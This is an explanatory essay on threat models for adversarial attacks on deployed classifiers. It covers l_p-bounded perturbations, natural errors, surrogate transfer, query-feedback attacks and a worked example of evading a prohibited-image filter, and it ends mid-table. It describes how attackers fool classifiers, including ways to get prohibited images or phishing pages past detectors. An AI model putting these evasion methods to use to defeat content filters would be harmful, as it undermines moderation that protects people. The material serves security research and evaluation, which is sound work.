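# Threat models for attacks on black-box classifiers: natural errors, transfer and bounded perturbations

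## The two pictures of the attacker

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, a malware detector sorts files into harmful and harmless ones, and an image classifier names the object in a photograph. Most classifiers today are machine learning models, which developers train on many labelled examples instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels.

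An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier's robustness depends on the attacker, so security researchers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they may submit and what resources they have. Researchers who study classifiers picture this attacker in two competing ways. In the first, the attacker takes an input that the classifier handles correctly and adds a small, carefully computed change. In the second, the attacker submits any input that the classifier gets wrong, including an ordinary, unmodified photograph. Most published robustness tests use the first picture, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

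### What the classifier gets wrong and what the attacker can see

Classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Developers measure these mistakes on a test set of labelled inputs that they kept out of training, and the share that the model gets wrong is its clean error. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports a clean error of 1.64% for one of several small networks trained to read handwritten digits. Clean error predicts performance only on inputs that resemble the test set, and an attacker has no reason to supply such inputs.

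Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim model, the classifier under attack. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of it. The most useful part of that knowledge is the gradient. For each number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's error would grow if that number rose slightly. This tells the attacker which way to change every pixel at once. A black-box attacker has access to neither the parameters nor the gradients. Some black-box attackers can send the model inputs and read its answers, which may include probabilities, though the number of tries may be limited. Others get no answers before the real attempt.

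Hiding a model's internals does not remove its mistakes. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues imagine changing a classifier that reports a probability for every category so that it reports only the most likely label. An attacker can no longer follow small changes in the probabilities, but the model still misclassifies the same images as before, and an attacker can often find such images by working on a different model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues therefore want defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They argue that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

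### How to measure a small change

A classifier receives a grey-scale image as a list of brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A perturbation is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. Researchers measure a perturbation's size with an l_p norm. Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker changes them by (3, 0, −4, 0).

- The l_0 size is the number of changed pixels: 2.
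- The l_2 size is ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 0² + (−4)² + 0²) = √25 = 5.
- The l_∞ ("l-infinity") size is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 4.

Brightening every pixel of a 25-pixel image by 1 again gives an l_2 size of √25 = 5, but the l_0 size is now 25 and the l_∞ size only 1. The choice of norm therefore determines whether the attacker can make faint changes everywhere, as a limit on l_∞ permits, or drastic changes in a few places, as a limit on l_0 permits.

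A bounded perturbation is one whose size stays within a fixed limit, epsilon (ε). All the inputs within that limit of a given image make up its norm ball. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, and Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, reports that an l_∞ limit of 8/255 became the standard because larger changes could alter the label a person would give. Under this limit, no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The change (3, 0, −4, 0) has an l_∞ size of 4/255, so it is well within the limit.

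Researchers care about how different two images look to a person, which l_p norms measure poorly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change but, for most images, is a large one under any l_p norm. For example, the shift turns a striped row of pixels (0, 255, 0, 255) into (255, 0, 255, 0), changing every pixel by the maximum possible amount.

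### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The OpenAI post defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopt this wording because it emphasizes the adversary who supplied the input and doesn't require the input itself to have any special property. A spam image drawn from scratch qualifies, and so does an unaltered photograph if choosing an input counts as designing it. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) read the definition this broadly in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, where the term in the title refers to unaltered real images that someone selected because they fool a model.

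Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is a small perturbation of an input that the model handles correctly. With δ for the perturbation, the condition that Basart gives reads

x′ = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and arg max f(x′) ≠ arg max f(x).

Here f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the input x, and arg max picks the category with the highest probability. The definition means that x′ lies inside the norm ball around x and the model gives it a different label. It rests on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the true category. It excludes both the spam image, which has no original x to be close to, and the untouched photograph.

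### How the small perturbation became the default

Research on attacking classifiers predates the focus on small perturbations. Carlini and colleagues trace the research back to 2004, and much of the early work dealt with spam. The restriction to small changes came from a separate interest in how neural networks generalise.

Szegedy and colleagues expected a network that recognises objects well to give the same answer on two nearly identical images. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r, measured in the l_2 norm, that kept every pixel within its legal range and satisfied f(x + r) = l, where f now denotes the predicted label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate numerical search. It succeeded on every sample they tried, for both digit classifiers and large photograph classifiers, and the altered images were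 hard to tell from the originals.

These changes affect the digit networks very differently from random noise. For the network with 1.64% clean error, changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a distortion of 0.058 corresponds to an l_2 size of about 1.6 (0.058 × √784).

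A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single gradient computation, and the l_2 norm with l_∞. They argued that an image file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to such a difference either. Their experiments on digits used much larger changes. With ε = 0.25, or about 64 of the 255 steps, a shallow classifier got 99.9% of the altered test digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. They justified 0.25 on the grounds that each pixel in the digits means either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Unlike the argument about file formats, this one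 allows visible changes as long as the image stays in the same category.

The norm ball also made testing easier. Counting errors on new inputs requires correct labels, and every point inside a small ball can be given the label of the image at the centre without a person checking it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow himself, l_p adversarial examples were meant in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. They judge that it has not, since the best solutions optimise the l_p metric directly and seem not to help under other threat models.

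The same paper counts well over fifty works that give the attacker a random input from the data and allow only a perturbation of limited l_p size. These rules remain common in new work. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines the perturbation by an l_p ball and treats white-box attacks as the most challenging threat. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also uses a norm ball, but cautions that the ball is "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

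### The case for an attacker who submits anything

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need to make a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input.

Hendrycks and colleagues add evidence that models share natural errors, meaning mistakes on real, unaltered inputs. They collected photographs that fooled one type of network, ResNet-50, and tested them on networks that had played no part in the selection. One of these, a DenseNet-121, correctly classified about 2% of the resulting set, ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard images of the same categories. Computed perturbations seem to transfer less widely. The paper cites earlier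 work by Su and colleagues as showing that most of them transfer only between models of the same family.

The rival position is that attackers don't need to compute gradient perturbations. It follows from two findings: attackers are often free to choose any input, and models share natural errors. An attacker can therefore look for errors on a freely available model and expect many of them to work on a classifier whose internals are hidden. A defence that increases resistance to small perturbations but raises clean error gives this attacker more mistakes to choose from, and Gilmer and colleagues list many such defences.

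All this assumes that the attacker is satisfied with any error on any input. Someone who has to get one particular picture past a filter gains nothing from other pictures that fool it. The DenseNet result also doesn't show that an attacker could obtain a chosen wrong label, because the pictures were selected only for the model being wrong, not for which wrong label it gave.

### The case for bounded perturbations

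Carlini and colleagues concede that the l_p threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats perfectly. Their defence of it is still strong, because a claim of robustness within a stated ε is precise enough for an experiment to refute. Nobody has a comparable formula for "an image that still shows the same person" or "a message that does not look suspicious". *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that well-defined metrics of this kind make threat models reproducible and comparable across studies. It also argues that robustness research mainly seeks long-term insight into neural networks, and only secondarily aims to protect deployed systems immediately. On that view, the lack of a realistic attacker matters much less.

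Bounded perturbations can also cause errors on almost any input. If an attacker may not alter the digits, the network with 1.64% clean error gives him only 164 usable ones in 10,000, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues turned every digit into an error. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that, for any input and any target label, it is possible to find a similar input that the network assigns to that label. A collection of natural errors offers no such guarantee to an attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified.

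Even where there is no attacker, a worst-case search can reveal failures that random testing misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. If an adversary deliberately searches for the failure and does not find it, that is much better evidence that the system is sound.

A network that classifies digits almost perfectly, but gets all of them wrong after a change that leaves them legible to people, has not learned to recognise digits as people do. Goodfellow and colleagues compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that works well only on naturally occurring data. The difference between networks and people may be smaller than this suggests. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations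 from several networks reveals shapes that people can recognise, a frog in one case, so at least some of what affects the networks' classifications is also visible to people.

Carlini and colleagues write that robustness to l_p perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but that a model without the first almost certainly lacks the second. The reasoning is that an attacker who may submit any input may also submit a slightly altered image. This reasoning is weaker where the attacker cannot make the alteration. Malware, for example, has to keep working after every change, and its author may not know which features of the file the detector uses. Even a mathematical proof of robustness within the l_p ball does not settle whether a model is secure, since *Position* (2025) argues that research on such proofs does not match the needs of model security and may even harm it.

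Goodfellow co-authored the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but dissented on one point. His co-authors hold that a classifier with more mistakes should be easier to attack. He replies that, for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and transfer them between models. Computed perturbations meet this standard when the attacker has gradients or a good substitute for them, and natural errors meet it when the attacker can choose the input freely. That freedom varies with the classifier's use. Spammers can write any message that sells, while people trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter need that picture to stay recognisable. Anyone testing a classifier, or judging someone else's published robustness score, must therefore first ask which attacker the classifier has to withstand.

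## Writing down the threat model

Carlini and colleagues warn that without a written threat model, claims of robustness are often either impossible or trivial to refute. A defender who never described the attacker can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, while a promise of robustness against everyone can be refuted with a heavily altered image. Gilmer and colleagues add that the rules should make it possible for either side to win. There is little to test if a practical attack always succeeds or a practical defence always works.

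*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It recommends starting with the people who might want to abuse the system, then asking what they can do and how they would do it. It also reports that vulnerabilities were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. An evaluator should therefore write down whether a test covers the model alone or the system around it. Seven choices remain: the goal, the allowed inputs, the starting point, the attacker's knowledge, the feedback, the number and cost of queries, and the order of moves.

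### Goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label. When a classifier has two categories, each input has only one possible wrong label, so the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error still matters. Carlini and colleagues note that defenders against malware may care only about harmful programs classified as harmless. An evaluator who also counts harmless programs flagged as malware is including errors that inconvenience users but that this attacker has no reason to cause.

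Choosing between a targeted and an untargeted attack is harder when there are more than two categories. Suppose an image filter uses the labels "nudity", "violence" and "allowed", and blocks everything except "allowed". If it labels a nude picture as "violence", the picture stays blocked. The uploader needs the label "allowed", so an untargeted test, which counts any wrong label as a success, would overstate the danger.

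The evaluator should also check whether the attacker needs a classification error to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a better sign classifier would not prevent this.

### Allowed inputs and starting point

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five rules for what an attacker may submit. The two perturbation rules require the attacker to start from an input they did not choose. The other three allow the attacker to choose an input or make one from scratch.

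- Indistinguishable perturbation: nobody may be able to see the change. A driver might alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it but a police officer notices nothing. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that drivers would bother, since a clear spray that overexposes the photograph is simpler.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the change may be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the audience only wants to watch the fight.
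- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person. People whom a building has banned can wear any disguise that fools the face recognition cameras, provided the guards see an ordinary, uncovered face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content or payload. A malware author can write any program that does the intended damage.
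- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold whatever they like in front of its face recognition camera.

An evaluator can choose among these rules by asking first whether one particular item has to get through, and then who else will look at it. Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a badly cropped picture. The guards want to stop the attacker, so the disguise has to convince them as well as the camera. If the building has no guards, the attacker doesn't need to look normal, and the unconstrained rule applies.

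A bounded perturbation with a small ε comes closest to the indistinguishable rule. It suits research comparisons, but an evaluator protecting a real system has to explain why the attacker would stay within the limit.

The statement should give the starting point its own line, even where the rule seems to imply it. Gilmer and colleagues credit earlier spam research with distinguishing a spammer who wants to get any message through from one who wants to get a particular message through. Both face the same filter, but only the first can switch to a different message if the filter recognises the one they sent.

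The threat model should also record whether the attacker supplies an image file or has to present something to a camera. Evtimov and colleagues observe that customers of an online image-recognition service control every pixel they send, whereas in many other systems an attacker has to build an object or project a picture into the scene. These physical attacks take more money and skill.

### Knowledge of the victim model

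An attacker may know a network's architecture (how its layers are arranged) but not its training data or parameters. This happens, for example, when a company further trains a well-known public network on private images.

Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows the defence. This applies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the method is public and only a small key stays secret. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. A model's parameters are hard to replace, because the model must be trained again. Whether an attacker can extract them depends on how many queries the attacker can send. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks, cites a method for reconstructing a hidden model that needs at least four million queries for a classifier of small photographs.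 Few services would let one customer send that many unnoticed.

Gilmer and colleagues agree that a defender should expect to keep few secrets, but they warn that assuming too powerful an attacker makes the analysis overly pessimistic, and that work on white-box attacks should not displace defences against simple and likely attacks. Full knowledge is the safer assumption for someone who publishes a general defence, because they cannot know who will attack it. Someone with a fixed budget for protecting one filter also needs to know what outsiders can do this year, which a white-box test does not measure.

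An attacker who knows only part of the victim's setup has to guess the rest. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this problem while testing the classifiers of large technology companies. They wanted to train a surrogate model, a stand-in under the attacker's full control, but did not know the victim's dataset source, model architecture or balance (how its training images were divided between the categories), the three unknowns that the acronym stands for. The surrogate can match the victim or not on each, which gives eight scenarios, from C1, where all three match, to C8, where none does. An attacker can match the victim without knowing it, because both may pick the same public dataset and the most popular network. Mismatches arise when, for instance, the defender chooses a smaller network to save computation or adds copies of the rarer category. Without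 white-box access, the attacker does not know which scenario applies.

To measure the effect, Alecci and colleagues set up three two-category tasks: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, and trained three architectures on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. Each of the resulting 24 models per task served as a surrogate against all 24, including itself, so in scenario C1 a model is attacked with its own gradients. They tried seven computed attacks and six simple alterations, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.

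Architecture mattered most. The computed attacks did much better when surrogate and victim shared an architecture, and often nearly failed when they didn't. Each of the three tasks included 336 comparisons between a simple alteration and a computed attack. The simple alteration did better in 79, 81 and 101 of them, mostly where the architectures differed. The balance of the training data also mattered. In the men-and-women task, when only 20% of the victim's training images belonged to one category, the strongest attack could disguise images of that category whatever the surrogate's balance, but disguising images of the common category was very hard. Prohibited images may therefore be easy to disguise from a filter that has seen few of them in training.

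The evidence about the dataset source is harder to interpret. A statistical test found a difference for cats and dogs, but the two distributions of success rates nearly coincide there and differ more visibly for men and women. The experiment also allowed strong, visible changes, since it required a structural similarity of only 0.4 between the original and altered images, where identical images score 1. The results therefore provide little evidence about small perturbations, and Alecci and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to classifiers with many categories. Even so, an evaluator who tests transfer only between two models with the same architecture is assuming an attacker unusually lucky in matching the target's architecture.

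### Feedback and queries

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker is assumed to have. Their first criterion is whether the attacker can query the victim model before the real attempt. Someone who owns a device with the model locked inside it can do so as often as they like, but someone who emails malware to a stranger usually can't.

The survey distinguishes three kinds of feedback for an attacker who can send queries: only the model's chosen label, the scores of its k most likely categories ("top-k"), or the scores of all categories. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded. An evaluator should therefore record what the service returns, including anything an outsider can infer from its behaviour.

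The survey's other two axes are the quality and quantity of the auxiliary data, meaning the images the attacker already has. Quality depends on whether these images overlap completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data the victim model was trained on. Quantity is sufficient if the attacker could train a useful model on them. Many attackers download a trained model instead. Suya and colleagues classify these attackers by the data that model was trained on, because they benefit from that data even though they never see it.

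An attacker has either no access or one of three kinds of feedback, and data at one of three levels of quality and two of quantity, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Eight of these gaps concern attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the victim's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic situation, since anyone can gather loosely similar images from the internet but few can sample a company's private collection. They found only one attack designed for top-k feedback, although many commercial services return it.

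They tried to fill the top-k gap by adapting the Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the scores closer to the attacker's goal. With up to 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, their version clearly beat the existing top-k attack but still mostly lost to an attack that ignored the score and used only the label. An attacker can always discard extra information, so a service that returns scores should also be tested against the best label-only attacks. A good test result may also just reflect the lack of a suitable attack.

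Comparisons between attacks can mislead in a similar way when only one attack uses surrogate models. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF gave it four surrogates and compared it with the Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same help. Their version, Hybrid-Square, uses the surrogates to make candidate images, submits those to the target, and makes further queries only for the images that fail to transfer.

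| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

The combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. A defender who had relied on the published comparison and limited each customer to 500 queries would have wrongly felt safe from an attacker with surrogates.

The threat model should state how many queries the attacker can make and whether each one carries a fee, a delay or the risk of losing an account. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every component of a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so a system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs can be much harder to attack.

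### Order of moves

If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender has a large advantage. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any method that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed kind of input. The defender can collect examples and train the model to recognise them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and look for inputs it misclassifies.

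Several research teams published detectors for adversarial images. These worked against existing attacks, which is what a defender needs when reacting to a known campaign, but Carlini and Wagner then broke many of the detectors with attacks adapted to them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have prevented the dispute.

Spam filtering is a repeated game in which spammers and filter owners keep adjusting to each other. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier filter built to withstand the deliberate misspellings common at the time, although it could not stop every possible message. Testing against current attacks is useful for a filter that its owner updates often, but a model that will run unchanged for years needs a test against attackers who can adapt to it. Evtimov and colleagues criticise robust accuracy because it is measured against an attacker whose capabilities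 are fixed in advance, and because attackers who knew the defences have repeatedly beaten models with high scores.

### How NIST draws the lines

Organisations that want a common vocabulary can use the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which include classifiers, from generative ones.

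For predictive systems, the index in Vassilev and colleagues groups attacks mainly by the property they violate: availability, integrity or privacy. Integrity violations include separate entries for evasion (NISTAML.022) and black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), as well as several forms of poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its training data. In June 2025, NIST noted on its page for the publication that the page with this index contains an error, so anyone quoting an identifier should check for a corrected version.

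These entries are broader than the rules of Gilmer and colleagues. The identifier for black-box evasion doesn't specify whether the attacker had to use one particular picture or could choose any. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. This limit is sensible for a security taxonomy, but it can leave a gap in testing. If a filter misses some prohibited pictures, that inaccuracy becomes a security problem once somebody searches for them. If the security team leaves accuracy to the developers, and the developers assume that nobody is searching, neither will test the filter against such a search.

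### A filter for prohibited images

Consider a social network that uses a classifier to block prohibited images. One attacker whom Gilmer and colleagues describe is a harasser who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person. A complete threat model for the harasser could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The label "allowed" for this picture |
| Allowed inputs | Content-preserving perturbation: any alteration that leaves the person and the scene recognisable |
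| Starting point | Imposed: the picture the harasser has |
| Knowledge | The general method and public image models, but not the filter's architecture, parameters or training data |
| Feedback | A label: the post appears or it doesn't |
| Queries | Very few, since the network may close the account after one blocked upload |
| Order of moves | The network trains the filter, the harasser reacts, and the network can later remove the post and retrain |

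Gilmer and colleagues give reasons for several of these entries. The picture must clearly show the victim, but the alteration can be obvious because viewers are neither helping nor guarding against the harasser. It may be unrealistic to assume that the harasser has full knowledge of the filter. Users can report a picture that gets through, which limits how long it stays up.

The relevant test starts from prohibited pictures that the filter blocks. The evaluator crops each one, draws on it or changes its background, and also applies perturbations computed on public models. The evaluator then reports the share of pictures with at least one version that gets through within the allowed number of tries. Averaging over all altered versions would be wrong, because the harasser needs only one success.

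The starting point is different for a troll, Gilmer and colleagues' term for an attacker who wants to get an objectionable picture onto the network and doesn't care which one. The input rule changes from content-preserving perturbation to content-constrained input, while the other fields can stay as they are. Because the troll doesn't need to alter anything, the most important number becomes the share of unaltered prohibited pictures that the filter misses.

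Some invented figures show how far the two tests can diverge. Suppose the filter misses 2% of prohibited pictures, and altering the blocked ones gets 60% of them through. The harasser then succeeds with 2% + 0.98 × 60% ≈ 61% of pictures. The network considers a defence that lets only 30% of altered pictures through but raises the share of missed pictures to 4%. The defence is a clear improvement against the harasser, whose success rate falls to 4% + 0.96 × 30% ≈ 33%.

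If a troll has 50 different pictures and may submit them all, and the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one picture gets through unaltered is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% with the original filter and 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87% with the defence. If the network closes an account after every blocked upload, the troll needs about 50 accounts on average to get one picture through the original filter and about 25 with the defence. The defence therefore makes the troll's work easier whether or not the network closes accounts. A network that expects both attackers has to run both tests and decide how much weight to give each.

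### When an unstated assumption decides the result

An evaluator can find gaps in a written threat model by trying two plausible entries for each field. If switching between them would change the verdict on the classifier, and the threat model doesn't specify which one applies, it is incomplete.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrate this with Madry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which was designed for an l_∞ limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In 2018 it was the best available, and many researchers had failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues used it as a stand-in for the image filter, requiring that the image still show the same digit rather than the same person. They kept every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, and changed the rest of the background however they liked. The defence classified none of the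 resulting images correctly.

They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if that caused no error. This attacker needed no gradients, training data or knowledge of the architecture, and the median number of queries before an error was 6. A larger ε would not fix the defence, because a norm ball wide enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits, and a model cannot give every image in that ball the same label and be correct on all of them.

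Whether the defence counts as secure therefore depends on the allowed inputs. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays within the limits the defender announced. In their example, a defence claims robustness to changes with an l_2 size of up to 1.5. An attack with an l_∞ size below 0.1 may teach researchers something useful, but it does not refute that claim. On a digit image with 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l_2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, well above the limit. By the same standard, the background attack does not refute the claim of Madry and colleagues. An evaluator deciding whether to use their defence in a filter against the harasser would still have to record its 0% accuracy under content-preserving changes, alongside its accuracy within the l_∞ limit.

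## What attackers of deployed classifiers do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what attackers want, what they will bother to do and what they can access. An evaluator can check these assumptions against recorded attacks, inputs that caused problems for a deployed classifier, and what operators let outsiders see. Most of this evidence suggests that attackers don't usually compute small perturbations, but a 2025 attack on Gmail's malware defences shows that one who does can succeed.

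### Five motivating stories

Papers on defences against small perturbations often justify the work with a story about a criminal or saboteur. Gilmer and colleagues examined five of these stories. They asked whether the attacker needs the perturbation to be small, and whether someone with the same aim would prefer a method unrelated to machine learning.

In the most common hypothetical attack, a saboteur alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The saboteur does not need to be subtle, and knocking the sign over takes far less skill than the obvious alterations researchers have made to physical signs. Self-driving cars must also cope with signs blown down by the wind and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. Even without saboteurs, their designers therefore need controls that tolerate detection errors.

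A driver who alters a licence plate to fool a traffic camera has a reason to hide the change from the police. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can challenge the ticket in court, so fooling the software only guarantees that a person looks at the picture. Fake mud or a retractable cover would stop both the software and that person from reading the plate.

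Two more attack scenarios are unconvincing because a human checks the result. In one, an intruder wears glasses designed to make a checkpoint's face recognition camera mistake the wearer for an authorised person. If a guard is present, a high-quality prosthetic disguise would be better, because it could fool both the guard and the camera. In the other, a forger alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction will see the mismatch, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner than for a traditional forgery.

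Malware is different because its writers have a strong motive to fool classifiers, but Gilmer and colleagues find the limits that defence papers place on their methods implausible. In those papers, the attacker starts with a randomly chosen malicious file and can change only a few of the features that the detector extracts. Real malware writers can rewrite the whole program. Some already produce polymorphic viruses, which encrypt their harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it.

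These arguments are about what a sensible attacker would do, and Gilmer and colleagues call their own alternative scenarios sketches. Recorded attacks are better evidence of what attackers do.

### Attacks on record

In image spam, spammers put an advertisement inside a picture to get it past filters. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the spammer made the entire image from scratch, so it did not have to resemble an original. Pirates who crop or re-film boxing matches start from a particular recording but change it in large, obvious ways. Others have hidden films inside 360-degree videos. Even the people who fooled the smartphone app Not Hotdog for fun did so without machine learning expertise.

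Criminals also alter images to get past security software. Phishing sites imitate the login pages of real companies to steal passwords, and some detectors look for this resemblance. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, an entry in the security vendor's catalogue of phishing techniques, describes ready-made kits that vary layouts, colours, backgrounds and logos almost without limit. Some kits draw the logo with code, change the page title at every visit, or encode the login form's text for the visitor's browser to decode. These examples show that criminals use such tactics, but not how often. The changes can be visible as long as the victim still trusts the page, so the non-suspicious input rule fits these attacks better than a norm ball does.

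### The case that real attackers don't compute gradients

The most direct study of what attackers of deployed classifiers do is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by a team that included employees of Meta and the security company Norton. It argues that attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

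Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, some 9,000 samples fell close to the boundary between the detector's two categories and needed manual review by experts. The team examined these samples by hand to find out why they were hard to classify. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. A small subset of the others used evasion techniques known for decades. Two members of the team later presented 11 tactics that phishers use, according to *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML*, Robust Intelligence's summary of their 2023 conference talk.

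The phishing data is useful because it comes from a product that criminals were trying to evade, but the company selected only samples that made the detector uncertain. If a phisher's computed perturbation had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the data would not have included that page. The study therefore shows what causes many of the detector's difficult cases, but it cannot show what its most successful opponents do.

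A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers. The first layers block high-volume attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer cannot easily tell which component blocked a message. A threat model in which the attacker gets instant answers from one neural network would not fit this system, even if it described the network perfectly.

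The third case study is a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Query counts are therefore an incomplete measure of the resources an attack takes, because a phisher in a hurry might prefer the method that needs almost twice as many queries.

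Apruzzese and colleagues found that research rarely measures what an attack requires beyond the number of queries. Of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, they classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, but it covered only expenses, and none counted human effort. An evaluator can fill this gap by recording the hours and expertise that each test attack took, as well as its queries.

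Later papers on network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of a break-in, repeat the conclusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the position paper for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites work led by Apruzzese when it states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. These citations add no new observations of attackers, but the 2026 paper does give reasons to expect few such attacks in this field: intruders lack the detector's gradients, outsiders are not meant to query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely.

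Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious in their conference slides than in their title. At the end of the slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### What operators let outsiders reach

What attackers can do depends on their access to the system. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, of whom 201 answered every question. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including whether third parties could see the training data, the model or its outputs, and how many inputs they could submit.

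In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents described a system in which an outsider could both see the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. A black-box attack doesn't require seeing the model, and when the researchers dropped that condition, the share rose to 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries that operators allow with the number that published black-box attacks need.

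| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
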